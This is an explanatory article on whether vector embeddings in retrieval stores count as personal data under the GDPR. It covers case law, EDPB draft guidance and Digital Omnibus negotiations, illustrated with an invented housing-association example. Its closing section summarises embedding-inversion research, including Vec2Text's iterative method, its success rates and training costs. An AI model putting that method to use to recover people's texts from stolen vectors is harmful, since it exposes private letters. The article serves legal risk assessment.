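# Vector embeddings in retrieval stores: whether they are personal data, and what access and erasure require

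## What a retrieval store keeps, and the legal terms that matter

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions from documents that were not in its training data. Software searches the documents for passages relevant to a user's question and passes them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Most RAG systems search by meaning, either alongside keyword search or instead of it. To do this, they store an embedding of every passage, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a second model computes from the text.

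Data protection law covers documents about people, but whether it also covers the vectors made from them is harder to decide. Although a vector contains no names or words, it comes from a text about someone, and software can use it to find that text again. If vectors are personal data under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the people those texts describe can ask to see what an organisation holds and can sometimes have it erased. Otherwise, the GDPR does not stop the organisation from keeping and sharing the vectors long after the documents are gone.

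Germany's federal and state data protection regulators (the Datenschutzkonferenz) state in their joint guidance, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), that people have their GDPR rights over the vector database to the extent that it processes personal data. This leaves open whether the vectors themselves are personal data. Bavaria's data protection commissioner for the public sector (BayLfD) goes further in a short note, *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, which states that vectors made from personal data generally remain personal data. The note explains in one sentence that a similarity search lets someone draw conclusions about the underlying content.

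### A housing association's letters

In an invented example, a housing association has split its tenants' letters into 10,000 short passages, called chunks. Its software embeds each chunk separately, and the association keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each. At 32-bit precision a number takes four bytes, so each vector takes 3,072 bytes and the whole set takes about 31 MB, small enough to copy to a phone in seconds. Maria Keller, a tenant, appears in 14 chunks, nine from letters she wrote and five from neighbours' letters about her. A cloud host runs the store on the association's behalf, and an independent analytics firm receives a copy of the vectors only.

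### From letter to vector

Suppose Keller writes a two-page letter about mould in her bedroom. The association's software turns the letter into clean text and keeps some facts about it as metadata. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the metadata includes headings, timestamps and authorship. Metadata can identify people even when the text does not. BayLfD warns that Word and PDF files regularly contain their authors' names, which are personal data whatever the document is about.

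Then the software splits the text into chunks. The simplest method is to cut after a fixed number of characters, but the Datenschutzkonferenz points out that this can break up connected ideas. The splitter in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tries to keep paragraphs whole, then sentences, then words. Neighbouring chunks often share some text to preserve context. The system in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) uses a default overlap of 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

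A sentence near a cut in Keller's letter can sit in two chunks, and deleting one of them leaves the sentence in the other. A chunk from the middle of the letter may refer to her only through the words "I" and "my bedroom". A text search for "Keller" would miss that chunk, but the sender field in its metadata ties it to her.

An embedding model next converts each chunk into a vector. The model in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* has 109 million parameters, accepts at most 384 tokens at a time and produces 768 numbers, the same size as in the housing case. Those numbers take up 3,072 bytes, while 384 tokens of English are very roughly 1,500 characters. The vector therefore takes up about twice the space of the longest text this model can embed, although size alone does not show how much of the text anyone can recover from it.

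The numbers are useful because the model gives texts of similar meaning vectors that lie close together. A human reader can learn nothing from a single number. The Datenschutzkonferenz writes that nobody can trace why a chunk received its particular embedding or exactly what that embedding means.

### Search by closeness

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors **a** and **b**:

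cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖), where ‖**a**‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

It runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Suppose vectors had three numbers instead of 768. A caseworker asks which flats have damp, and the embedding model turns the question into **q** = (1, 2, 2). Keller's chunk about mould has the vector **a** = (2, 1, 2). A neighbour's chunk about where Keller parks has **b** = (2, 2, −1). Each of the three has length √9 = 3, so the denominator is 9 both times:

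- cos(**q**, **a**) = (2 + 2 + 4) / 9 ≈ 0.89
- cos(**q**, **b**) = (2 + 4 − 2) / 9 ≈ 0.44

The mould chunk comes first, even if it doesn't contain the word "damp". Some stores use straight-line distance instead, including Chroma, an open-source vector database, by default. The ranking is the same for vectors scaled to length 1, because the squared distance between them equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

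The question has to go through the same embedding model as the chunks, or the comparison would be meaningless. The system then takes the *k* closest chunks, where the operator sets *k*. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call this retrieval step the primary decision in a RAG system, since it determines which parts of the documents the language model can use. A computer can compare the question with every vector in a store of 10,000. Larger stores use a vector index, a data structure that finds close vectors without checking them all. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers the main designs.

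Finally, the system combines the retrieved passages with the question to form a prompt, which *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) calls an augmented prompt, and the language model answers from that. The Datenschutzkonferenz stresses that the system assembles this prompt afresh each time and that this does not change the language model. It therefore considers the contents of a retrieval store easy to update, delete and disclose, unlike what a model absorbed in training.

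### The text beside the vector

The language model in that last step takes text as input rather than the 768 numbers, so the system must be able to fetch the text. The convenient place to store it is next to the vector.

Common software makes this easy. According to Chroma's *Adding Data*, a record needs an identifier and either a document, an embedding or both, and metadata is optional. If a user supplies only documents, Chroma computes the embeddings automatically. In Chroma's *Getting Started*, a sample query about Hawaii returns the sentence "This is a document about pineapple" in plain text at a distance of 1.04, followed by one about oranges at 1.24. The field for embeddings comes back empty, so a person can use such a system without ever seeing a vector.

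Qdrant, another vector database, stores each item as an identifier, a vector and a readable "payload" of labelled values. In the Qdrant connector for LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting documents to language models, the field that holds the text is named "text" by default.

The store can also hold the words in less obvious places. In its glossary, the Datenschutzkonferenz gives the example of a database of triples, each containing a chunk, its token sequence and its vector. A token sequence is a row of code numbers, but anyone with the right table can turn it back into text. Systems of the kind described in *Agentic Large Language Models* also keep a keyword index beside the vectors for finding exact names and reference numbers, and "Keller" would be an entry in that index. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models*, a match on any one chunk makes the system fetch the entire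 original document, so the originals have to stay available as well.

While the association holds Keller's chunks in plain text, it matters little how the law classes the vectors, because the text is personal data and access and erasure requests cover it anyway. The vectors' own status starts to matter in three situations.

One is incomplete deletion. Chroma lets users store only embeddings and metadata, keep the documents elsewhere, and link the two with identifiers. It recommends this for very large files. An organisation that works this way can delete the letters from its document system and still have all 14 of Keller's vectors in the index.

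Another is a recipient like the analytics firm, which never had the text.

The last is a leak. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in retrieval systems, lists leakage from the vector database as a separate risk, and exposed databases are easy to find. The security company UpGuard (2025) surveyed 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet in April 2025 and got data out of 406 of them without logging in. Most held little beyond experiments, but one contained customer support chats. Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services* describes an open Weaviate database with private email conversations and an open Qdrant database with customers' personal details and purchases, both readable without special tools. Both companies sell protection against such leaks, but the more important limit on their evidence is that they found readable text. Those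 leaks exposed personal data whether or not vectors themselves are personal data. Only a theft of vectors alone, such as the association's 31 MB, would test that question, and neither company reports one.

### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a living person. Identification may be indirect, so a chunk can be personal data even if it contains no name. It also does not matter who wrote the text. The five chunks from neighbours' letters relate to Keller and will usually relate to the neighbours too, so one chunk, and perhaps one vector, can be two people's personal data.

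Under Article 4(5), pseudonymised data can be tied to a person only with additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. If the association replaced "Maria Keller" with "tenant 4417" throughout its letters and locked away the list matching numbers to names, the letters would be pseudonymised. They would still be personal data for the association, because it has the list. The vectors at the analytics firm are somewhat similar. They carry no names, but the association holds identical copies with identifiers attached and could match the two sets within minutes.

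The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, meaning data that do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, put draft guidance out for consultation in July. The draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), states that the same information may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone.

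These definitions are under negotiation. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament at that point, and the 2016 wording remains law until a new text passes.

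### Who answers for the store

A controller decides why and how to process personal data, alone or jointly with others. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The housing association is the controller of its retrieval store, and the cloud host is its processor.

The distinction also affects whether data count as personal. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB judges a processor's data from the controller's perspective. It gives the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The records are personal data for the agency too, because the retailer can identify the customers. By the same logic, the cloud host could not call the vectors anonymous just because its own staff cannot interpret them.

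The analytics firm is in a different position because it sets its own purposes. The EDPB's comparable example is a hospital that passes excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute, where whether the excerpts are personal data is judged from the institute's perspective. The same 31 MB file could therefore be personal data for the host but anonymous for the firm. If it is personal data for the firm too, the firm is a controller in its own right, and Keller can also send her requests there.

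Two rights matter most for those requests. Under Article 15, a person can have the controller confirm whether it processes their personal data and, if it does, get a copy of the data and information such as the purposes, the recipients and the planned storage period. Under Article 17, a person can have the controller erase their personal data without undue delay if one of six grounds applies, such as that the controller no longer needs the data. The controller doesn't have to erase data covered by an exception, such as a legal duty to keep them.

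## The legal test for personal data, and whose means count

A vector is personal data if it relates to a living person who is identified, or identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used. Otherwise, it is anonymous. The phrase about means comes from recital 26 in the GDPR's preamble, and most of the argument in court has been over whose means it covers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) developed the test in five judgments between 2016 and 2025. They concerned website logs, an exam script, truck identification numbers, a press release, and comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. None involved embeddings, so applying the rulings to vectors means arguing by analogy.

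### Does a vector relate to anyone?

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the professional body that set it for the personal data it held about him. The body withheld his exam script, which it did not consider personal data, and the Irish regulator agreed. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that the script was personal data because his answers showed what he knew and how he reasoned, and the examiner's comments assessed him. The comments were also the examiner's personal data, because they expressed the examiner's opinion.

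Under *Nowak*, information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation give an example of each. A medical record relates to the patient by its content. The value of a house relates to the owner by its purpose when the tax office uses it to calculate the owner's tax. Location data that a taxi company collects to plan routes relates to the drivers by its effect, because it also shows when they take breaks.

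In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the case about the bank, the CJEU held that a person's opinions are necessarily closely linked to that person. A regulator therefore doesn't have to examine the opinions' content, purpose or effect before finding that they relate to that person, according to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). Keller's complaints about the mould relate to her simply because they are her opinions. What her neighbours wrote about her parking relates to her because of its content, and to them because it is their opinion.

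It is harder to decide whether the vectors relate to a tenant. The EDPB writes that information may relate to a person even if the link is not apparent and only further processing would reveal it. The EDPB chiefly has aggregate statistics in mind, but the point applies easily to numbers that no human can read. It weighs against the argument that a vector describes a text and contains nothing about a tenant, since it records where a model places one passage among others.

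How the vectors are used also matters. The housing association keeps them so that caseworkers can find Keller's letters and act on them, which looks like a link by purpose. The analytics firm might only count how many chunks concern damp. It would not be evaluating or influencing any tenant, so the link would rest on content alone. The answer would then depend on how much of Keller's letter the vectors retain, which only experiments can settle.

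### Information in someone else's hands

In *Breyer* (2016), the CJEU held that data can be personal even if no single organisation holds everything needed to identify someone. German federal websites had logged visitors' dynamic IP addresses, which changed with each connection. Only a visitor's internet access provider knew which subscriber had used which address. The court held that the addresses were personal data for the website operator if it had legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's information.

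German law did not let the provider give the name directly to the operator. But an operator under cyber attack could go to the competent authority, which could obtain the name from the provider and start criminal proceedings. The legal commentary *ECJ paves the way for analysis and evaluation of pseudonymised data* says the addresses counted as personal data only because of this option. The EDPB draws the general rule from the case that if the law gives a holder a way to get the missing information, that way counts as a means reasonably likely to be used.

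*Breyer* also excludes any means that the law prohibits, or that would require so much time, cost and labour that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant.

The CJEU went further in *Scania* (2023). A German trade association for independent parts dealers wanted the truck maker Scania to give its members repair data in a usable form, including vehicle identification numbers. The CJEU held that such a number becomes personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to an individual, though it is not personal data in itself. The registration certificate, for instance, shows the number with the holder's name and address. If the parts dealers could make that link, the numbers were personal data for them and, indirectly, for Scania when it made them available, even if Scania could not identify anyone itself.

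Under this ruling, a company that sells or publishes vectors may be passing on personal data if the recipient can identify people from the vectors, even if the company itself can't.

*OC v Commission* (2024) concerned how skilled that recipient might be. The EU's anti-fraud office had issued a press release about alleged research funding fraud by a Greek scientist. It left out her name but gave details such as her nationality and her father's place of work, and a journalist worked out who she was. The General Court, the EU's lower court, held that the press release did not make her identifiable, but the CJEU disagreed. As the EDPB explains, a press release is meant for journalists, some of whom have better research skills than an average person, so their means had to count. By the same reasoning, an organisation that posts its vectors on a site for machine learning researchers should expect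 readers who know how to attack those vectors.

### The bank, the auditor and the codes

After Banco Popular Español failed in June 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, which was carrying out a valuation. Each comment had an alphanumeric code in place of its author's name, and the SRB kept the information that linked codes to people.

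Several authors complained that the SRB had never told them that Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU institutions, agreed. The General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed. The case fell under Regulation 2018/1725, which applies to EU institutions and defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

In its oral pleading, the EDPS (2025) relied on the regulation's recital 16, which matches recital 26 of the GDPR and counts means of identification that might be used by the controller "or by another person". On that reading, the comments would remain personal data in anyone's hands because the SRB could match the codes to names. The CJEU disagreed, reasoning in a passage quoted in Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) that the recital's test "would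 be deprived of any practical effect" if pseudonymised data were always personal data for everyone. If the existence of a key were enough, there would be no need to assess the means of identification.

However, the CJEU set the condition that Deloitte must not be in a position to undo the pseudonymisation. PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers* quotes a further condition, that the measures must in fact prevent Deloitte from attributing the comments to their authors, so a promise not to try would not be enough.

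The SRB still lost on the point it had taken to court. It had to tell the people whose data it collected who would receive that data. The CJEU held that this duty arises when the controller collects the data, and that only the controller's perspective matters at that time. The SRB therefore had to name Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The CJEU set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

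Stalla-Bourdillon notes in *Between nuance and caution* that the CJEU had not previously addressed transfers of pseudonymised data to third parties, at least in these terms. The commentary *ECJ paves the way for analysis and evaluation of pseudonymised data* finds no compelling explanation in the ruling of why the comments should not be personal data for Deloitte. That objection seems fair, because a comment in someone's own words can identify its author whatever code is attached. Its importance is limited, though, since the duty to inform did not depend on Deloitte's position. The ruling is good authority for the principle that data can be personal for one holder only, but weaker authority for the idea that replacing names with codes is usually enough.

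### One file, several answers

Under these rulings, whether a person is identifiable depends on who holds the data as well as on the data itself. Keller is identifiable to the association, which has her letters. Whether she is identifiable to the analytics firm depends on what it could do with the numbers, what else it could lawfully obtain and where it might send the file.

The association's duties stay the same even if the firm could never identify any tenants. The vectors remain personal data in the association's hands, and after *EDPS v SRB* the association has to tell tenants that the firm is a recipient.

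The EDPB bases its draft guidelines on this relative view. It first asks for whom the data are supposed to be anonymous, then assesses each of those holders separately. The main exception is a processor, such as the cloud host, for which the EDPB applies the controller's perspective (paragraph 15). Otherwise, a controller could escape the GDPR by outsourcing the work.

In the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context so that they can be treated differently, which does not require learning their name. In one of the EDPB's examples, websites send an advertising company the pages a visitor has read, together with a code derived from the visitor's browser and device. The company never learns who the visitors are, but it recognises them across sites and chooses adverts for them, so the data are personal for it. If the analytics firm could tell that a group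 of vectors came from one tenant and flagged that tenant as a frequent complainer, it would be identifying Keller in this sense, even without seeing the name.

### How likely identification has to be

The likelihood of identification does not have to be zero for data to be anonymous. Under paragraph 22 of the draft, it has to be insignificant in reality. The EDPB judges this by objective factors:

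- the properties of the data, such as how unique and precise the records are
- the setting, including any effective and permanent limits on access
- the additional information that would identify people, and how likely the holder is to get it
- the cost and time of getting it
- the technology available now and reasonably foreseeable developments

A holder's own lack of skill matters little to the test. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company finds that a certain technique would re-identify the people in a dataset it wants to share. Its business partner can't perform the technique but could easily hire someone who can, so the technique still counts among the partner's means. The same would apply to an analytics firm with no machine learning staff if a contractor could recover text from its vectors.

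The EDPB also warns against relying on a holder's lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and can change. A company may identify someone by accident, or because outside circumstances force it to. The value of the identified data matters only so far as it offsets the cost and effort of getting them.

Cost and time offer little protection against re-identification. According to the EDPB, most documented techniques need limited resources and run in reasonable time on ordinary hardware, and it expects AI agents to make them cheaper. Finding the extra information needed can still be difficult, particularly if it is spread across several organisations. Because re-identification usually becomes more likely over the years, the EDPB considers it good practice to repeat the assessment periodically. Anonymous data can become personal again, and the organisation then has to account for what it does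 with them.

### Passing the data on

Paragraph 21 of the draft applies *Scania* and *EDPS v SRB* to later recipients. Suppose the analytics firm is reasonably likely to pass the vectors to a research company, and nobody can rule out that the research company has the means to identify tenants. In the EDPB's view, the vectors are then personal data for the transfer and for the research company's use of them. They also indirectly become personal data for the analytics firm, even if it could not identify any tenant itself.

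Under that rule, a transfer matters only if it is reasonably likely. If it is, the firm must be able to rule out that the recipient has the means to identify people from the vectors. A firm that wants to treat its vectors as anonymous therefore has good reason not to share them.

The association might require the firm to promise by contract never to attempt identification and never to share the file. Under paragraph 34, such a promise does not count as a legal prohibition, even if it binds both parties, because they can revise or ignore it. It therefore cannot take a means of identification out of the test, as a statute forbidding identification can. The promise may make identification less likely, but only as a complement to technical measures, and the association would have to consider whether it could verify and enforce it.

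### People who break the law

Even a statutory prohibition on identifying people protects only against those who obey it. The EDPB reads the CJEU's statements on prohibited means as applying to parties whom the law effectively restrained. Its list of possible holders of the data includes rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals, although not every assessment has to cover all of them.

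Its starting assumption is still that people follow the law. Under paragraph 33, evidence of a concrete risk can override that assumption. Such evidence might show that nobody enforces the prohibition, that breaking it would be advantageous, that the data are poorly protected, or that others have broken it in comparable situations.

The draft gives the example of a media company that wants to share data with a public authority. Only the company holds the information that would identify people. The authority respects the law, so the data are anonymous for it. But the company's network security is going out of date, and hackers have broken into its systems and those of other media companies before. Someone who intercepted the shared data could probably also steal the identifying information, so the data would not be anonymous for that person. The company decides to upgrade its security and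 then test again.

The association and its analytics firm fit this example closely. A thief who took only the firm's 31 MB file would have a set of numbers, but one who also broke into the association would have matching vectors with identifiers and letters attached, and could tell which numbers belonged to Keller without any special technique. The assessment of the firm's copy therefore includes the security of the association's own systems. Such a break-in is hard to dismiss as far-fetched, because UpGuard found that about a third of the Chroma databases it surveyed returned data without a login.

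The EDPB does not treat every imaginable theft as decisive, though. In another example, a research institute keeps a table of patients under strong security but accepts that it may still leak. To identify a patient in it, someone would need to know the patient's sex, year of birth and general postcode, and that the patient is in the table. The institute concludes that a leak is extremely unlikely to reach a friend or relative who knows all this. The significance of a leak therefore depends on what the recipient would know. For a vector file, that means asking who might hold, or be able to guess, the original letters.

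### Mixed datasets

Retrieval stores usually contain several kinds of text. Some of the association's 10,000 chunks may be standard paragraphs about bin collection that relate to nobody. Under paragraph 36 of the draft, a dataset as a whole is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. Otherwise, the GDPR applies to the entire dataset, unless the organisation treats its parts separately.

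One identifiable tenant is therefore enough to bring the whole file within the GDPR. The EDPB also counts a re-identification technique as successful if it works on a single person in a large dataset, provided the result is reliable enough to act on. In its example, someone infers the salaries of all employees in an organisation but gets only one right. The technique has failed if they can only guess which one. An average success rate could mislead in either direction. A method that recovers one chunk in a thousand still matters if the attacker can tell which one is correct.

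### Three criteria and a confusing word

To make the legal test usable, the EDPB sets three technical criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of values that relate to a single person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect a person's record with data about the same person elsewhere. The EDPB thinks data are likely to pass if no one has recorded the information elsewhere and it does not correlate with similar information about the person from other contexts.
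- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is specific to one identifiable person and meaningful for that person's rights and interests.

Data that pass all three are anonymous. If they fail one, they are not automatically personal, but the organisation has to look further. For example, if a record stands out, the organisation next has to ask whether someone could use it, perhaps with linked data, to single a person out.

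That second step matters a great deal for vectors because practically every vector in a store is unique. Two different passages will almost never produce the same 768 numbers. Uniqueness alone can't be the test, since it would make even the vector of a paragraph about bin collection look like personal data. A unique vector is harmless if it leads to no one, so an organisation needs to know whether anyone could get from the numbers to Keller.

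An organisation can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences between holders and asks whether re-identification is possible at all. Under the contextual approach, it examines what each holder has and could do. The simplified approach is more cautious than the law requires, and the EDPB explicitly says it is not an alternative legal standard, so failing it would not prove that the analytics firm was breaking the law. It is still a sensible place to start, since a dataset that passes needs no further work.

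According to a rule of thumb in the draft, re-identification is more likely to succeed against individual records with "high dimensionality". The EDPB defines dimensionality as the amount of information available on each person, such as the number of columns in a table. Engineers use the term differently and call a vector of 768 numbers 768-dimensional. An embedding's length therefore doesn't make it high-dimensional in the EDPB's sense. The embedding model in the housing example produces 768 numbers whether a chunk is one word or a full page of medical history.

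The dimensionality of Keller's data, in the EDPB's sense, depends on how much her chunks reveal and how many of them a holder can link to her. The EDPB uses "record" for all the values known to relate to the same person. The association knows that 14 vectors concern Keller, so for the association they form one record. For the firm, which has no identifiers, they may be 14 unconnected records with little in each.

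### An older draft on pseudonymisation

The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), adopted eighteen months before the anonymisation draft, take a broader view of what is personal. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, data remain personal under the guidelines if the controller "or someone else" can link them back to an individual.

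The two drafts lead to the same result for the association but not for the analytics firm. Under the older draft, the vectors would be personal data for the firm simply because the association can match them to tenants. Under the newer draft, that would depend on whether the firm itself could identify the tenants, including by using anything it could obtain from others.

The January 2025 draft predates the judgment in *EDPS v SRB* by almost eight months. Lexgo's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on pseudonymisation* criticised it for leaving out the CJEU's existing case law on identifiability and for not waiting for the pending ruling. When the EDPB opened the draft to consultation until 28 February 2025, it said that this would leave room for later case law. The EDPB's web page for the guidelines marks the consultation as closed and refers to a final version adopted afterwards, but gives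 only the draft's date, 17 January 2025, so anyone who relies on the guidelines should check which version they have. Guidelines don't bind the courts in any event, so the judgment and the 2026 draft are safer guides than the January 2025 text on what the firm holds. The older draft's practical advice on separating and protecting the additional information is unaffected.

### The attempt to rewrite the definition

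In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the relative view into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal's recital, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), information is not personal data for an entity that lacks means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. The proposed Article 4(1) added that information would not become personal for that entity merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain entities.

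Supporters present the change as a clarification. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, argues in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the legal test should be whether the organisation holding the data can realistically identify someone. This has practical appeal because a small firm can find out what its own staff and tools can do much more easily than what everyone else can do. A definition in the statute would also spare the firm from piecing the rule together from five judgments.

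Opponents think the proposal goes beyond the case law. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion, and the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports. The Council of the EU recorded that member states' delegations pointed out that means of identification keep evolving and questioned the power that Article 41a would give the Commission.

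The opponents have the stronger argument about what the proposal would change. Its basic idea, that data can be personal for one holder and not for another, restates *EDPS v SRB*, but its sentence about later recipients would be a new rule. In *Scania*, the CJEU treated the identification numbers as personal data for the truck maker because the recipients could identify people, and it relied on that reasoning again in *EDPS v SRB*. Under the Commission's wording, the analytics firm could treat the vectors as anonymous while preparing to sell them to a company that specialises in recovering text. The buyer would have duties under the GDPR, but the analytics firm might have none. One can defend that as a policy, since it puts the duties on whoever is able to identify people.

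The member states opposed the redefinition early. A draft dated 20 February 2026, leaked to Euractiv and Politico, left it out, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. France and Poland welcomed the deletion in written comments to the Council of the EU in March, although Poland remained open to dealing with the issue another way.

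By April, a majority of delegations supported the deletion. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) confirms this, and also drops Article 41a and proposes Article 29a in its place. Article 29a would move parts of recitals 26 and 28 into the body of the GDPR and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents anyone but the controller from identifying people. The opinion would not directly bind companies or national regulators, but it could lead to a binding decision in a particular case.

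The digital rights network EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus*, counted the dropped redefinition among several steps in the right direction. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position the Council adopted in October. Rudl writes that the definition of personal data only appears to stay the same, because the Council intends its new pseudonymisation rules to make AI training easier. How much those rules would change in practice will depend largely on the EDPB's opinion.

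The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reported on 1 July that Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading Parliament's work on the package, had said the reform should not amend the definition. Parliament's negotiators presented a first draft report later that month. Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027. As of December 2026, the Commission's redefinition has no backing from the Council and faces opposition from a leading negotiator in Parliament. An organisation that classifies its vectors today has to apply the 2016 definition as the CJEU interprets it, including the rule on later recipients.

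## Recovering text from embeddings

The analytics firm has 31 MB of numbers but none of the letters. Whether it could identify Keller from those numbers depends partly on embedding inversion, which is the reconstruction of all or part of a text from its vector. Published results range from an unordered list of words to a perfect copy of the sentence, depending mostly on the length of the text and what the attacker has besides the vector.

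### Why a vector can give away its text

An embedding model, or encoder, would be of little use for search if small differences in wording didn't change its output. If a caseworker searches for "Keller mould bedroom", Keller's letter should be a closer match than another tenant's letter about mould. The embeddings therefore have to depend at least a little on names as well as topics.

A vector also has plenty of room for such detail. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token takes about 15 bits, so a 32-token sentence takes about 480 bits. A vector of 768 32-bit numbers has 24,576 bits. Two different sentences are therefore unlikely to have the same vector, though this doesn't prove that the vector contains the sentence. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, found no evidence that such collisions hindered inversion.

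If practically every text has its own vector, someone with access to the encoder could in theory recover a text by embedding every possible text until the vectors match. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible 32-token texts, so matching works only for someone who already has a short list of likely texts. Attackers without such a list would use inversion methods.

### From word lists to sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, aimed to recover the words in a sentence from its vector, but not their order. They embedded 200,000 sentences from a collection of books and trained a classifier to predict from each vector which words its sentence contained. They then targeted the vectors of 100,000 other sentences from the same collection. One version of the classifier made a separate yes-or-no prediction for every word in the vocabulary. Another predicted the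 words one after another, taking into account those it had already predicted.

Against an encoder called ALBERT, the yes-or-no version recovered only 49% of the words in the sentences, but 96% of the words it predicted were correct. The one-after-another version recovered 72%, and 77% of its predictions were correct. Training on Wikipedia articles instead of books lowered these results only slightly.

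Song and Raghunathan also tested an attacker who had a full copy of the encoder and could calculate which words would move a vector towards the target. Against three of the four encoders, this attacker did worse than one who could only submit text and get vectors back, so keeping an encoder's inner workings secret offers little protection.

A word list can be revealing, but it doesn't show who did what. The words "Keller", "neighbour" and "threatened" could come from a letter by a victim or a letter about a culprit.

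A 2023 method called GEIA produced whole sentences. It fed the vector to a language model in place of the first word and trained the model to write out the original text. The output read more like ordinary prose than the word classifier's, but it was no more accurate. When Morris and colleagues ran both methods on 32-token passages from Wikipedia, neither reproduced any passage exactly, and GEIA's word overlap with the originals was slightly lower.

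### Guess, embed, compare, revise

Morris and colleagues got much further with a method they called Vec2Text, which uses the encoder to check and improve its own output:

1. A first model generates a rough guess at the text from the target vector.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same encoder that produced the target.
3. A second model takes the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors, and generates a revised text.
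4. The attacker embeds the revision and repeats the process, for up to 50 rounds in the experiments. A wider search follows several candidate texts at once and keeps those whose vectors are closest to the target.

One example is a sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had his name right but his birth date and birthplace wrong, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The fourth guess matched the sentence exactly, including punctuation, with a similarity of 1.00.

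The results depended heavily on text length. In the table, exact match is the percentage of texts the method recovered without error. Token F1 measures how many words the original and recovered texts share, regardless of order, on a scale from 0 to 100. GTR-base is an open encoder that produces vectors of 768 numbers, and ada-002 was then a leading commercial encoder from OpenAI.

| Encoder | Text length in tokens | Exact match, first guess | Exact match, 50 rounds | Exact match, 50 rounds and wider search | Token F1, wider search |
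|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% | 99 |
| ada-002 | about 32 | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% | 96 |
| ada-002 | about 81 | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 84 |

Most of this success depends on access to the encoder. In a separate comparison, Vec2Text recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while a version that revised its guesses without embedding them recovered 4.2%.

Training a model to recover text from embeddings took modest resources even in 2023. Embedding five million training passages of 70 tokens cost $35 at OpenAI's prices, and the slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors. Both figures matter for the legal test, which counts cost and time among the objective factors.

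Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiments with the published models and got nearly the same figures for GTR-base at 32 tokens (94% recovered exactly) and for ada-002 at 81 tokens (8.1%). But the only published ada-002 model was trained for texts of up to 128 tokens, and it recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts exactly, against 60.9% for the unpublished model that Morris and colleagues had trained for that length. An attacker therefore does best with a model trained on texts about as long as the target.

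### Attacks that need less

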